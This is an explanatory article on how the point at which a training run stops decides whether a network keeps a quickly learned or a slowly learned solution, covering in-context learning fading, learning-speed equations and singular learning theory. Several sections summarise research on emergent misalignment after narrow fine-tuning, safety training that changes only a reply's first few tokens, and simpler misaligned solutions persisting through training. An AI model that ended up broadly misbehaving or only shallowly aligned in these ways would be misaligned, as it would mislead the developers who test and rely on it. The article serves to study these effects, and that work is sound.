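# Safety implications of training runs stopping before slower neural network solutions take over

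## Fast and slow solutions, and why the stopping point matters

A neural network can often do its training task in more than one way, and the way it learns first is not always the one it would end up with if training continued. Most training runs stop somewhere in between, so the model that a developer tests and releases may have a quickly learned behaviour that longer training would have replaced. Whether that is a safety problem depends on which behaviour the developer wanted.

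In a small experiment reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to label handwritten characters. Each training example shows eight characters with their labels and then a ninth without one. Three of the eight are drawings of the same character as the ninth, so the network can find a match and copy its label (in-context learning). But each character also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels in its weights (in-weights learning). To tell which method the network was using, the researchers tested it on familiar characters with new, arbitrary labels that applied only within a single example, so it had to use the labels in that example to answer correctly. At one point in training, the network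 did this successfully. Much later, its accuracy on the test fell back towards chance, although it labelled the training examples correctly at both points and its training loss kept falling slightly in between.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller network on a similar task and found that the later behaviour was a hybrid rather than plain recall. The weights supply the pairing of character and label, but the right label still has to appear somewhere in the input.

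### The training vocabulary

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts to reduce a loss. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on some data. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, averaged over the text. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss on it is 0.69, and if it gave 0.99, the loss is 0.01.

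Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. It works out how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

A training step is one update to the network's weights. Networks learn some solutions faster than others because of the gradient. A change that would greatly reduce the loss on its own has a large gradient from the start, while a change that helps only once several other parts of the network are in place may have almost no gradient for a long time.

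Many runs add weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. In plain gradient descent, this amounts to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, known as L2 regularisation. When two solutions fit the data about equally well, weight decay can determine which one the network learns. Singh and colleagues used a moderate amount of weight decay to keep in-context learning from fading, at least for as long as they trained the network.

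A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. A long run produces many checkpoints, and developers choose which one to release.

Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of example replies, such as refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and the updates make high-scoring replies more likely. The grader may be a second model trained on human preferences or a program that checks answers. Safety fine-tuning can use either method. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) treats all these later stages as ways of changing the data the network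 learns from, so that developers shape its behaviour only indirectly.

To measure how far a later stage has moved a model from its base, researchers compare the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities, and the sum runs over every possible next token x. Identical models have a divergence of zero. Suppose a fine-tuned model opens its reply with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the base model splits evenly between them. The divergence is about 0.37. It is only loosely a distance, since swapping the two models gives 0.51. Because the divergence is calculated separately at each position, it can show where in a reply the training had an effect.

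KL divergence also turns up inside the training objective. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, writes the standard goal of safety training as minimising

λ × expected harm + KL(model‖base)

where λ sets how heavily harm counts. The second term penalises drift from the base model and helps to preserve its abilities. With that penalty in place, even a run of unlimited length would end in a compromise between the two terms.

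### Fast solutions, slow solutions and the crossover

A fast-learned solution is a way of doing the training task that the network acquires early in a run. The asymptotically preferred solution, or slow solution, is the one the network settles on if the same training continues long enough. "Preferred" means only that the updates lead there with the given network, data and settings, not that the solution is better or safer.

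The crossover is the point in training when the slow solution begins to determine the network's behaviour. It can be gradual. In their later experiment, Singh and colleagues located it by swapping the labels of the two characters in the input. A network that uses the labels in the input gives the swapped label, while one that relies on its stored pairings gives the old one. The two solutions are in balance when the network gives each label half the time, and both are present for a long stretch of training before and after that point. Transience means that the losing behaviour appears and later disappears within one run. The stopping point is the step whose checkpoint the developer keeps, whether or not training continued past it.

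In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) argue that the relative speeds at which different parts of a network learn determine which solution appears first. They call this account differential learning kinetics. It differs from the natural guess that a network memorises until it runs out of capacity and only then finds a more general solution.

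The more general or flexible solution can be either the fast one or the slow one. In grokking, a well-known effect in small networks, the network first fits its training examples and only much later gets new examples right, so the more general solution is the slow one. In the handwriting task, the more flexible behaviour comes first and then fades, so Singh and colleagues describe it as in a sense the opposite of grokking. We therefore cannot infer that a behaviour is the one worth having just because it arrived late.

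"Long enough" is also hard to define in practice, because every run has to stop at some point. An experiment that Chan and colleagues published in 2022 used the same handwriting setting and stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked, so the ability looked permanent. Most of the runs that revealed the fading lasted up to 50 million steps. In some small networks with an extra type of layer, Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning fade and then return, which made them reluctant to say how those networks would end up. Claims about a slow solution therefore depend on the longest run that someone has tried. So far, the clearest crossovers come from small networks on artificial tasks, and applying these findings to large language models requires further evidence.

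### Why runs stop when they do

The most obvious reason to stop a training run early is cost. For a fixed amount of computation, a large model that stops early can outperform a smaller one trained until it has nearly stopped improving. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates from fitted curves that the most efficient plan stops when the loss is about 10% above the value the model would eventually reach. This plan reaches the same loss as training a smaller model to within 2% of its own limit, but with 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less computation. Many developers now train small models well past the efficient point, but they also do this to save money, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards.

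The learning rate schedule can also determine when a run stops. Under the common cosine schedule, the learning rate rises quickly, then declines along a smooth curve to about a tenth of its peak. According to *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), this schedule works best when the curve's length matches the length of the run, so developers have to fix that length in advance. By the end, the learning rate is generally too low for much further progress, and raising it again makes the loss jump. Developers can instead hold the rate constant and lower it only in a short final phase, often a fifth of the run or less. They can start that phase at any time, so they can decide later when to stop.

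A falling learning rate can also give a run what *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) calls "the appearance of convergence", because the weights barely move and the loss flattens as the rate approaches zero. A loss curve that flattens for this reason is weak evidence that the slow solution has arrived, or that there isn't one.

Validation scores, meaning results on data held back from training, determine the stopping point in many other cases. The same paper uses them in two ways. For fine-tuning, the researchers used checkpoint selection, training for the whole planned period and then keeping the checkpoint with the best evaluation score. For pretraining, they used early stopping, ending a run once the evaluation loss had failed to improve for 1,500 steps in a row. They raised that limit to 7,500 for one model because they suspected it was still learning. Its loss had long flat stretches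 before improving again, and the shorter limit would have ended the run during one of them.

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on other data. This problem becomes more pressing as developers run short of fresh text and repeat what they have. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens. Validation loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their low point sooner. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained models delayed the low point, so when overfitting begins also depends on other choices in the setup.

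All of these stopping rules depend on a cost or a score. If the slower solution takes over without changing the chosen score, the switch will not trigger any of them, and a developer can stop training before or after it without knowing which.

### What a stopped run can leave behind

If the fast solution is the one developers want, stopping early protects it and further training puts it at risk. In-context learning in the handwriting task is an example. It fades gradually while the loss improves, so Singh and colleagues warn that developers might not notice it disappearing, and suggest that some runs should end before the budget runs out. The safety example is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that models had learned most of the narrow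 task before the broad misbehaviour set in, so an earlier checkpoint could often keep the narrow skill without the misbehaviour.

If the slow solution is the wanted one, early stopping leaves an inferior substitute that may pass the same tests. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild form of this in models of 35 to 130 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The models became good at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences first where the key phrase had appeared in their training text, and only later where it had not. They would therefore have passed a test made of familiar phrases before they could handle unfamiliar ones.

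Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise the same possibility for alignment, the problem of getting a system to try to do what people want. A simple, misaligned solution might persist for part of training before the intended, more complex one takes over, even if the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. They extend a result from Bayesian statistics to gradient descent, with supporting evidence from small networks. Nobody has yet shown this happening with a large model's values. If it does happen, longer training on the same data would help, which is the opposite of the lesson from emergent misalignment.

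A third possibility is that a behaviour can stay shallow however long training runs, because the training objective gives no further push towards anything deeper. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern they call shallow alignment. Young proves that if those opening tokens already settle whether the reply is harmful, the harm term in the objective has zero gradient at every later position. Deepening the behaviour would therefore require a different objective or different data.

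*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a related but less absolute explanation. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already tends to continue it, so there is little left to learn from the later tokens. On this account, the training signal at those positions is small but not necessarily zero, and a small signal sustained for long enough could still produce a slow solution.

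It is still unclear whether learning speeds can explain why short safety fine-tuning stays shallow. If they can, training for more steps with the same data and objective should extend the change further into the reply, but it should not do so if Young's condition holds. A long training run with no change would be harder to interpret, because we can't distinguish a very slow solution from an absent one until the slow one appears.

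Learning speeds measured early in a run may not predict what the model would do later, even in small networks. Nguyen and Reddy calculate that the time a network takes to acquire in-context learning depends exponentially on its starting weights, and Singh and colleagues caution against assuming that a network will keep its current strategy because that strategy looks stable. A useful forecast would need to detect the slow solution while the fast one still controls the output.

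## How learning speeds decide which solution a stopped run contains

Nguyen and Reddy studied a network small enough that a few equations describe the competition between its two solutions. The equations show how one solution can prevent the other from forming, and how a solution that forms first can later fade. Experiments on other small networks support much of this account but contradict its assumption that the two solutions develop independently.

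### Two ways to label an item

Nguyen and Reddy generated K random items, each a list of 63 numbers, and gave each item a fixed label of +1 or −1. Every training example shows the network N of these items (usually 100) with their labels, then repeats one without its label. As in the handwriting task, the network can either copy the missing label from the context or memorise it.

The network has two main parts. An attention layer compares the last item with those in the context and passes on a weighted mix of their labels. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of simple layers that processes one position at a time, can memorise which label belongs to which item. In the full network, the attention layer's output goes through the MLP, which makes the two hard to separate. Nguyen and Reddy therefore also built a simplified version in which each part produces its own score for the label +1, and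 the network adds them:

total score = MLP score + attention score

A logistic function turns the total score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 5 gives more than 99%. The researchers assumed this additive version rather than deriving it from the full network. They checked that it behaved the same way, then tested its predictions on the full network.

Two numbers describe the attention part. The first, β, sets how strongly attention concentrates on the matching item, and w sets how much the copied label counts towards the score. The share of attention that goes to the match is

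e^β / (e^β + N − 1)

With 100 items in the context, this share is 1% when β is 0, 60% when β is 5, and more than 99% when β is 10. In-context learning requires both w and β to be large. If w grows while attention is still spread evenly, the network copies an average of mostly irrelevant labels. If β grows while w is 0, attention settles on the right label, but that label has no effect on the output. This is why the gradient towards in-context learning is so small at the start.

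### How memorising slows in-context learning

Early in training, gradient descent changes the two numbers at these rates:

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

Here t is training time, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that has little effect at first. The important factor is c₁, the probability that the MLP on its own assigns to the wrong label, averaged over all K items. c₁ starts at 1/2, when the MLP has learned nothing, and would reach 0 if the MLP memorised every label perfectly.

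Because c₁ multiplies both rates, reducing c₁ from 0.5 to 0.05 makes in-context learning ten times slower, even if nothing in the attention layer has changed. By then the MLP has removed most of the loss that copying could remove, which Nguyen and Reddy describe as "explained away". In their simplified network, the MLP and the attention layer share no weights and don't compete for space. They compete only because both reduce the same loss.

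At first, this competition affects mainly the attention part, which contributes so little to the score that it barely changes how fast the MLP memorises. Meanwhile, β and w grow slowly, but each makes the other grow faster, so in-context learning appears abruptly after a long plateau.

If the MLP cannot memorise anything, so that c₁ stays at 1/2, the time until in-context learning arrives is

t_ICL ≈ N√(2π) · e^(−β₀)

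where β₀ is the starting value of β, assumed to be close to zero, and w starts at 0. With 100 items in the context and β₀ = 0, this comes to about 251 units of time. (The units are proportional to training steps, but the theory does not fix how many steps make one unit.) A slightly better start, β₀ = 0.2, cuts the time to 205, and β₀ = −0.2 lengthens it to 306. This is the sensitivity to starting weights that makes forecasting difficult. In the full network, the median time grew in proportion to N, as the formula predicts.

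### Speed or capacity

Whether in-context learning arrives at all depends on how long the MLP takes to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy measure this with

I_K(∞) = 2 ∫ c₁(t) dt, taken over the whole of an endless run

This is the total amount of useful learning time that the MLP leaves for the attention part. While c₁ is 1/2, each unit of training counts in full, and as the MLP memorises, each unit counts for less. In-context learning appears only if

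t_ICL < I_K(∞)

Suppose c₁ decays exponentially from 1/2, falling by a factor of e (about 2.7) every T units. The total I_K(∞) is then T. In the case above, the attention part needs 251 units. If T is 1,000, in-context learning arrives after about 290 units of training. If T is 300, it takes about 540, because most of the later training contributes little. If T is 200, it never arrives. A developer who stopped at 400 units would find the ability missing when T is 300 or 200, but longer training would produce it only when T is 300.

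More items take longer to memorise. In separate experiments on MLPs without attention, Nguyen and Reddy found that I_K(∞) grows in proportion to K^0.7 for datasets of 500 to 50,000 items, so doubling the number of items lengthens memorisation by about 62%. They measured this exponent and had no theory to derive it from. Combined with the formula for t_ICL, it predicts that the number of items needed for in-context learning to win should grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The measured exponent in the full network was 1.41. This is good evidence for the theory, because an exponent measured in one kind of network predicted the behaviour of another.

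The same measurements are evidence against limited capacity as the explanation. If the MLP reached its capacity limit, c₁ would never reach 0, the total I_K(∞) would be infinite, and in-context learning would always arrive eventually. But with 100 items in the context, the switch to in-context learning came at a dataset size of about 10,000 items, and the MLPs could memorise datasets of that size almost perfectly. The network therefore had enough capacity to store the labels at the switch but had not stored them fast enough. Nguyen and Reddy accept that capacity may matter elsewhere. The total also becomes infinite if a few items are very common and the many rare ones never get memorised. Such a skewed distribution is closer to that of words in text.

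Small chance imbalances in the data also affect which solution the network reaches. When a context contains more +1 than −1 labels, the answer is slightly more likely to be +1, so following the majority helps a little. This pushes w up before attention has learned to pick out the matching item. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every context exactly 50 labels of each kind, many more runs failed to acquire in-context learning, and the number of items needed to acquire it rose sharply.

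### Why in-context learning can fade again

Once in-context learning has arrived, it slows memorisation in turn. The gradient that drives the MLP shrinks by a factor of e^(−w), which is about 1/190 when w is 5.25. Memorisation then continues very slowly, and whether it matters in the end depends on weight decay. With a penalty of strength λ on w, the loss is approximately

c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2

Here c₃ measures how much the MLP still has to memorise. It is the average of e^(−s), where s is the MLP's score for the correct label, so it starts near 1 and falls towards 0. The value of w that minimises this loss satisfies we^w = c₃/λ. The Lambert function W, which is the inverse of xe^x, gives the solution:

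w = W(c₃/λ)

As the MLP memorises more, copying reduces the loss by less, while the penalty for keeping w large stays the same, so w gradually falls. The table shows this for λ = 0.001, the setting Nguyen and Reddy used in their simplified network to make the fading happen sooner.

| c₃ | w | Probability the attention part alone gives to the copied label | Loss on training examples, without the penalty |
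|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 85% | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64% | 0.0006 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.00001 |

A run stopped at the first row contains a network that copies labels reliably and has memorised almost nothing. By the last row, the network has memorised the labels and the context barely affects its answers, so it would label familiar items correctly but perform at chance on new ones. Training accuracy would not distinguish these networks, because it is close to perfect in every row, and the loss improves from each row to the next.

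If the MLP is equally confident about every stored label, the crossover falls between the first two rows of the table, which is earlier than the table might suggest. The MLP's score for the stored label equals the score for the copied label when c₃ is about 0.054 and w is about 2.9. By the second row, where c₃ is 0.01, the stored label scores about 4.6 and the copied label 1.75, so the network answers with the stored label when the context gives a familiar item the opposite one. The attention part still works well at this point, and would give the copied label a probability of 85% if the MLP contributed nothing. A checkpoint can therefore contain a working solution that no longer determines the answer.

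This explanation of transience depends on the weight decay settings. With λ = 0, w keeps rising and in-context learning never fades. In the full network, Nguyen and Reddy reproduced the fading only when they penalised the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights. A stronger penalty made in-context learning fade sooner, and a strong enough one prevented it from appearing.

The original handwriting experiments do not fit this explanation well. In 2023, Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning fade without weight decay. Applying weight decay only to the attention layers did not stop the fading, but applying it to the MLP layers or the layers that encode the images made in-context learning last longer. The second result agrees with Nguyen and Reddy's account, since a penalty on the memorising part of the network should help in-context learning. But something besides weight decay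 must have favoured memorisation in the runs without it. Singh and colleagues suspected that attention always leaves a little weight on the wrong items, so that copying leaves some loss that memorising can remove.

Their other results mostly fit the idea that the solutions compete on how fast the network learns them. With 12,800 kinds of character instead of 1,600, each kind appeared less often, and in-context learning became stronger and faded more slowly. Moderately uneven character frequencies delayed both the peak and the decline of in-context learning. But when a few characters dominated the data, the network memorised those and never learned from context. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect.

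### The two solutions can share parts

The 2025 experiment by Singh and colleagues gives a closer look at what happens around the crossover. They trained a two-layer network with attention but no MLP, showing it two labelled characters and then a third to label, and ran four tests on its checkpoints:

- **In-context learning:** the labels in the context are arbitrary, as in the 2023 test.
- **In-weights learning:** neither the matching character nor its label is in the context. The network scored barely above chance.
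- **The hybrid solution:** the right label is in the context, but beside a different character.
- **Label swap:** this is the test described earlier for locating the crossover.

The network showed both in-context learning and the hybrid solution from about 3 million to 20 million training examples. A developer who stopped training in that range and tested for only one of them would miss the other.

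The two solutions also use the same second layer. For in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each character to the label that follows it. The second layer then finds the label with the matching information and copies it to the output. In the hybrid solution, the first layer processes each label by itself, and the second layer still selects and copies a label. To check this, Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout the run and replaced each one's second layer with the one from the end of training. For checkpoints after the initial flat stretch, this hardly changed the network's behaviour. Finding the circuit for in-context learning in a checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the network still uses it to learn in context.

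This sharing contradicts the idea that the two solutions develop independently. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, in-context learning should arrive soonest when memorising is impossible, because c₁ then stays at its maximum. Singh and colleagues made memorising impossible by reshuffling which label went with which character in every example, and the network got stuck on a long plateau. In-context learning emerged quickly on the ordinary data, which also allowed the hybrid solution, and on the reshuffled data when the researchers supplied a second layer from the end of an ordinary run.

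That second layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with networks that had trained only on data requiring the hybrid solution. Second layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million examples into training still enabled in-context learning, while earlier and later ones did not. The slow solution helped the fast one to appear while the slow one was only partly formed, but once it had fully formed, switching to the ordinary data no longer produced in-context learning. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

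The two experiments used different networks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen and Reddy's network has an MLP that can store labels on its own. Singh and colleagues' main network has no MLP, so both solutions have to use the attention layers. Language models have MLPs and many attention layers, so either pattern, or perhaps both, could occur in them.

Singh and colleagues also found a way to make in-context learning last. In the ordinary data, the matching character in the context is usually a different drawing from the one the network has to label. When they used the same drawing for both, copying became more reliable and in-context learning persisted, which supports their earlier suspicion about inexact matches. With this change, they also saw no decline in a larger, 12-layer network, but in-context learning fades slowly there and had not disappeared completely even without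 the change.

A small mathematical model helps explain the result. It has two solutions, one of which takes longer to learn because it has a component eight times as large, but reaches a slightly lower final loss. The faster solution appears first, and the slower one then replaces it. When the difference in final loss is removed, the faster solution stays. Learning speed therefore determines which solution appears first, while a small advantage, from lower loss or a lower weight penalty, can determine whether the slower one eventually replaces it. If a developer can remove that advantage by changing the data, the stopping point matters much less.

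### Where capacity does matter

Later work from Reddy's group shows that learning speed and capacity can both matter in the same network, at different levels of data diversity. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer networks on sequences from K random processes. Each process moves among ten states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A network can memorise the K processes, then recognise which one produced a sequence and recall its probabilities. It can instead estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for processes it has never seen.

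With fewer than about 94 processes, the network went straight to memorising from a crude early strategy based on how often each state appeared. Above that number, it learned the general method first, then gradually replaced it with memorising. The researchers estimate that with more than about 7,000 processes, it would keep the general method indefinitely.

The lower threshold depends on how fast the network memorises relative to how fast it learns the general method. The threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of the general method, without changing what the network could compute. It rose tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the MLP the identity of the process.

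The upper threshold seems to come from limited storage. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised process into predictions lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. Just below the threshold, memorisation can take a very long time to appear. The fitted curve for this delay contains a term proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of processes, and this term is 36 times larger at 6,000 processes than at 1,000. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

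So Nguyen and Reddy's 2024 finding that capacity did not matter was specific to the range they tested. The timing of the stop matters most between the two thresholds, where the same network can hold either solution. In Gibson and colleagues' network, the general and memorising methods both use the first attention layer to look at the previous state, and they differ mainly in the second layer. In the handwriting case, by contrast, Singh and colleagues found that the second layer was shared and the first layer changed.

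### One solution learned in stages

All of these accounts assume that two solutions compete. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue that the fast solution can be an unfinished version of the slow one. In their task, each context gives several inputs and outputs that follow one linear rule, plus some noise, and the model has to predict the next output. The training data use a limited set of rules, so the best strategy on those data is to memorise the rules.

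Models with fixed internal features, where training only changes how the features are combined, cannot build new circuits. In experiments, such models still became good at unfamiliar rules and then got worse. This happens because the memorising solution is a sum of terms of increasing complexity, and the model learns the simpler terms first. The sum of the terms up to third degree is close to the best general method. The later terms fit peculiarities of the rules in the training set.

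The theory predicts that memorisation depends on both the number of training rules and their statistical peculiarities. Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers, which can build new circuits. When they kept the number of rules at 256 but reduced a statistic that measures how far the rules depart from a bell-shaped distribution, memorisation began later. The transformers kept generalising throughout the run when the statistic was reduced to zero. The result is strong for this task, but the theory covers only linear rules with normally distributed inputs.

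The disagreement affects how a developer could intervene. If two separate parts compete, a developer might protect one by slowing or penalising the other. If the fast solution is a partly learned version of the slow one, there is no separate part to penalise, and the main options are to stop in time or change the data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a further explanation, discussed in the next section, based on a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity.

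### What may not carry over to language models

There is some evidence of similar behaviour in language models, mostly from fine-tuning. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, on eight questions about where particular people live. When a prompt named a different city from the one in the fine-tuning data, the original model always used the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised city. This shows that newly stored facts can override the context, but the experiment was very small and did not measure how fast either behaviour developed.

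Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found something closer to transience. As they fine-tuned language models to follow instructions, the models relied on the context more at first and then less, particularly where it contradicted their stored knowledge. This rise and fall matches the small experiments but could have other causes. Nobody has shown that a quantity like c₁ controls the timing in a language model.

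Nguyen and Reddy point out that a large model may contain many circuits that reduce the same loss. The gradient for each would then depend on all the others, including any that share its parts. Natural language also has no clear line between memorising and generalising. A model may also have no single crossover. In Chan and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, small transformers stopped using the context for common classes while still using it for rare ones. Similarly, a language model could be past the crossover for well-known facts but not yet for obscure ones.

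The small networks also train on the same items repeatedly, which gives slow memorisation time to catch up, whereas much of the text in pretraining is new to the model. Nguyen and Reddy came closest to pretraining conditions when they generated new items at every step, so that the MLP could not memorise and c₁ stayed near 1/2. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the variety and uneven word frequencies of language might explain why nobody had reported in-context learning fading in large language models. Fine-tuning on a small, repeated dataset is closer to the conditions in which in-context learning does fade.

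The equations also treat the learning rate as constant. In plain gradient descent, the time t in the equations corresponds to the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so a step at a tenth of the peak rate counts a tenth as much as a step at the peak. Under the cosine schedule, the last fifth of the steps contributes about 5% of the total. Raising the learning rate again in a later stage could restart the competition between solutions.

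Newer studies of small networks add to the doubt about which solution would eventually take over. Gibson and colleagues note that the loss often keeps declining slowly, so a network that still generalises might memorise with more training. One of Turnbull and Simon's models showed no memorisation after a billion samples, although their theory predicts that it eventually would. For a commercial language model, the question may not have a definite answer, because developers change the data, the objective and the learning rate from one stage to the next. Each stage can favour a different solution and end before the network reaches it.

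## Why a simpler, unintended solution can last until training is long enough

Nguyen and Reddy's equations describe one small network on one task. A more general theory treats learning as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. With little data, the trade-off favours a simple solution that fits slightly worse, but as the amount of data grows, it shifts towards a complex one that fits better. If the complex solution is the intended one, a run that stops too soon may leave the network with the simple one.

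The trade-off comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which gives a formula for when the simple solution should lose its advantage. But the formula describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent, and nobody has proved that it applies to real training runs.

### How a Bayesian learner weighs fit against complexity

A Bayesian learner does not settle on a single set of weights. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible weights, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. After n samples, the posterior probability of a set of weights w is proportional to

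φ(w) · e^(−nL(w))

where φ is the prior and L(w) is the average loss on those samples. As n grows, small differences in loss matter more. After 10,000 samples, weights with a loss just 0.001 higher are about 22,000 times less probable.

But a solution includes many slightly different weights that produce nearly the same behaviour, and its total probability, Z, is the sum of their probabilities. The free energy is F = −log Z, so a lower free energy means a more probable solution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that the free energy equals n times the expected training loss plus the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. A solution can therefore have a high free energy because it fits the training data badly, or because it works only for a narrow range of weights.

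The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how narrow that range is. If the loss may rise by at most ε above its minimum, the volume of nearby weights that stay within this limit shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. For a single weight w with loss w², the permitted range shrinks as √ε, so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A solution is complex in this sense if it needs many weights set precisely. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that this is different from having many parameters.

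*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates λ exactly for a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. One solution arranges the weights for five inputs as a regular pentagon and ignores the sixth input. Another arranges the weights for all six as a hexagon. The hexagon has a lower loss, but it requires particular values for three more parameters, which are the two weights and the bias for the sixth input. Its λ is 8.5 and the pentagon's is 7, a difference of 0.5 for each extra parameter.

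In larger networks, researchers have to estimate λ. They add noise to the weights while pulling them back towards the solution, then measure how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the solution)

where β sets how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss.

The free energy formula follows from the definition of λ. Only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum add much to Z, because the factor e^(−nL) makes the others negligible. The volume of those weights is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), so Z is roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), and

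F ≈ n · L + λ · log n

Here L is the loss at the solution and log is the natural logarithm. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, which can matter when n is small.

### When the balance switches

Suppose the simple solution has a loss that is higher by Δloss and a coefficient that is lower by Δλ, with both gaps taken as positive. The difference between the two free energies is

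F(simple) − F(complex) ≈ n · Δloss − Δλ · log n

The posterior puts more probability on the simple solution as long as this difference is negative, which means as long as

n / log n < Δλ / Δloss

Once n is above 3, n / log n keeps growing, so the complex solution eventually wins.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Δλ is 50. The switch then comes at about 54,500 samples if the loss gap is 0.01, and at about 671,000 if it is 0.001. The switch is abrupt. With the larger gap, the odds are about e^41 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 50,000 samples and about e^50 to 1 against it by 60,000. Early trends can also be misleading, because with the same gap the odds in favour of the simple solution rise until n reaches 5,000 (Δλ divided by Δloss) and only then start to fall.

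The loss gap is an average over the training data, so it is small when the two solutions rarely behave differently. If the simple solution adds 1 to the loss each time it goes wrong, the gaps above mean it goes wrong on 1% and 0.1% of the data. The learner would switch after seeing about 545 of these distinguishing cases at 1%, and about 671 at 0.1%. The number of distinguishing cases therefore matters more than the total amount of training. If they made up 10% of the data, the switch would happen earlier, after about 4,200 samples.

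### Why a perfect specification may not be enough

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this formula to argue that perfectly specified data can still leave a model misaligned. They call a specification perfect when only the intended behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss. They imagine a developer who supplies a constitution and thousands of pages of guidance that together pick out one way of behaving. Following all of it may require many special rules and fine moral distinctions. A rough heuristic that complies on most training inputs could need fewer precisely set weights, so it would have a lower λ. A Bayesian learner with enough data would still reach the intended behaviour, but with less data it could settle on a simplified version.

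The researchers also expect compression to make the problem worse. Developers often remove weights from a finished model, or store them less precisely, to run it on cheaper devices. This tends to make the model simpler but less accurate.

To apply the argument to ordinary training, the paper assumes that gradient descent at a given step behaves like a Bayesian learner with some number of samples, and that this number grows as training goes on. It gives no way to convert steps into samples. A switch at 54,500 samples therefore can't be converted into a number of training steps, and a developer can't use the formula to determine when it is safe to stop.

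The argument also assumes that the misaligned solution is the simpler one. This is plausible if the intended solution is a long list of human values with many exceptions, but it does not follow from the theory. λ depends on the network and the data as well as the behaviour, so we cannot judge it from a verbal description of the behaviour. A general rule may need fewer precisely set weights than a collection of special cases, in which case the trade-off would favour the general rule early in training.

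### When the simple solution is the general one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a task like Turnbull and Simon's. Each sequence gives up to 16 examples of one linear rule, which is drawn from a fixed set of 1 to 32,768 rules.

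The general solution is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates a linear rule from examples while keeping its coefficients small. It works for rules that were not in the training set. The specialised solution averages the rules in the training set, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. It has a lower loss on the training data but does badly on new rules.

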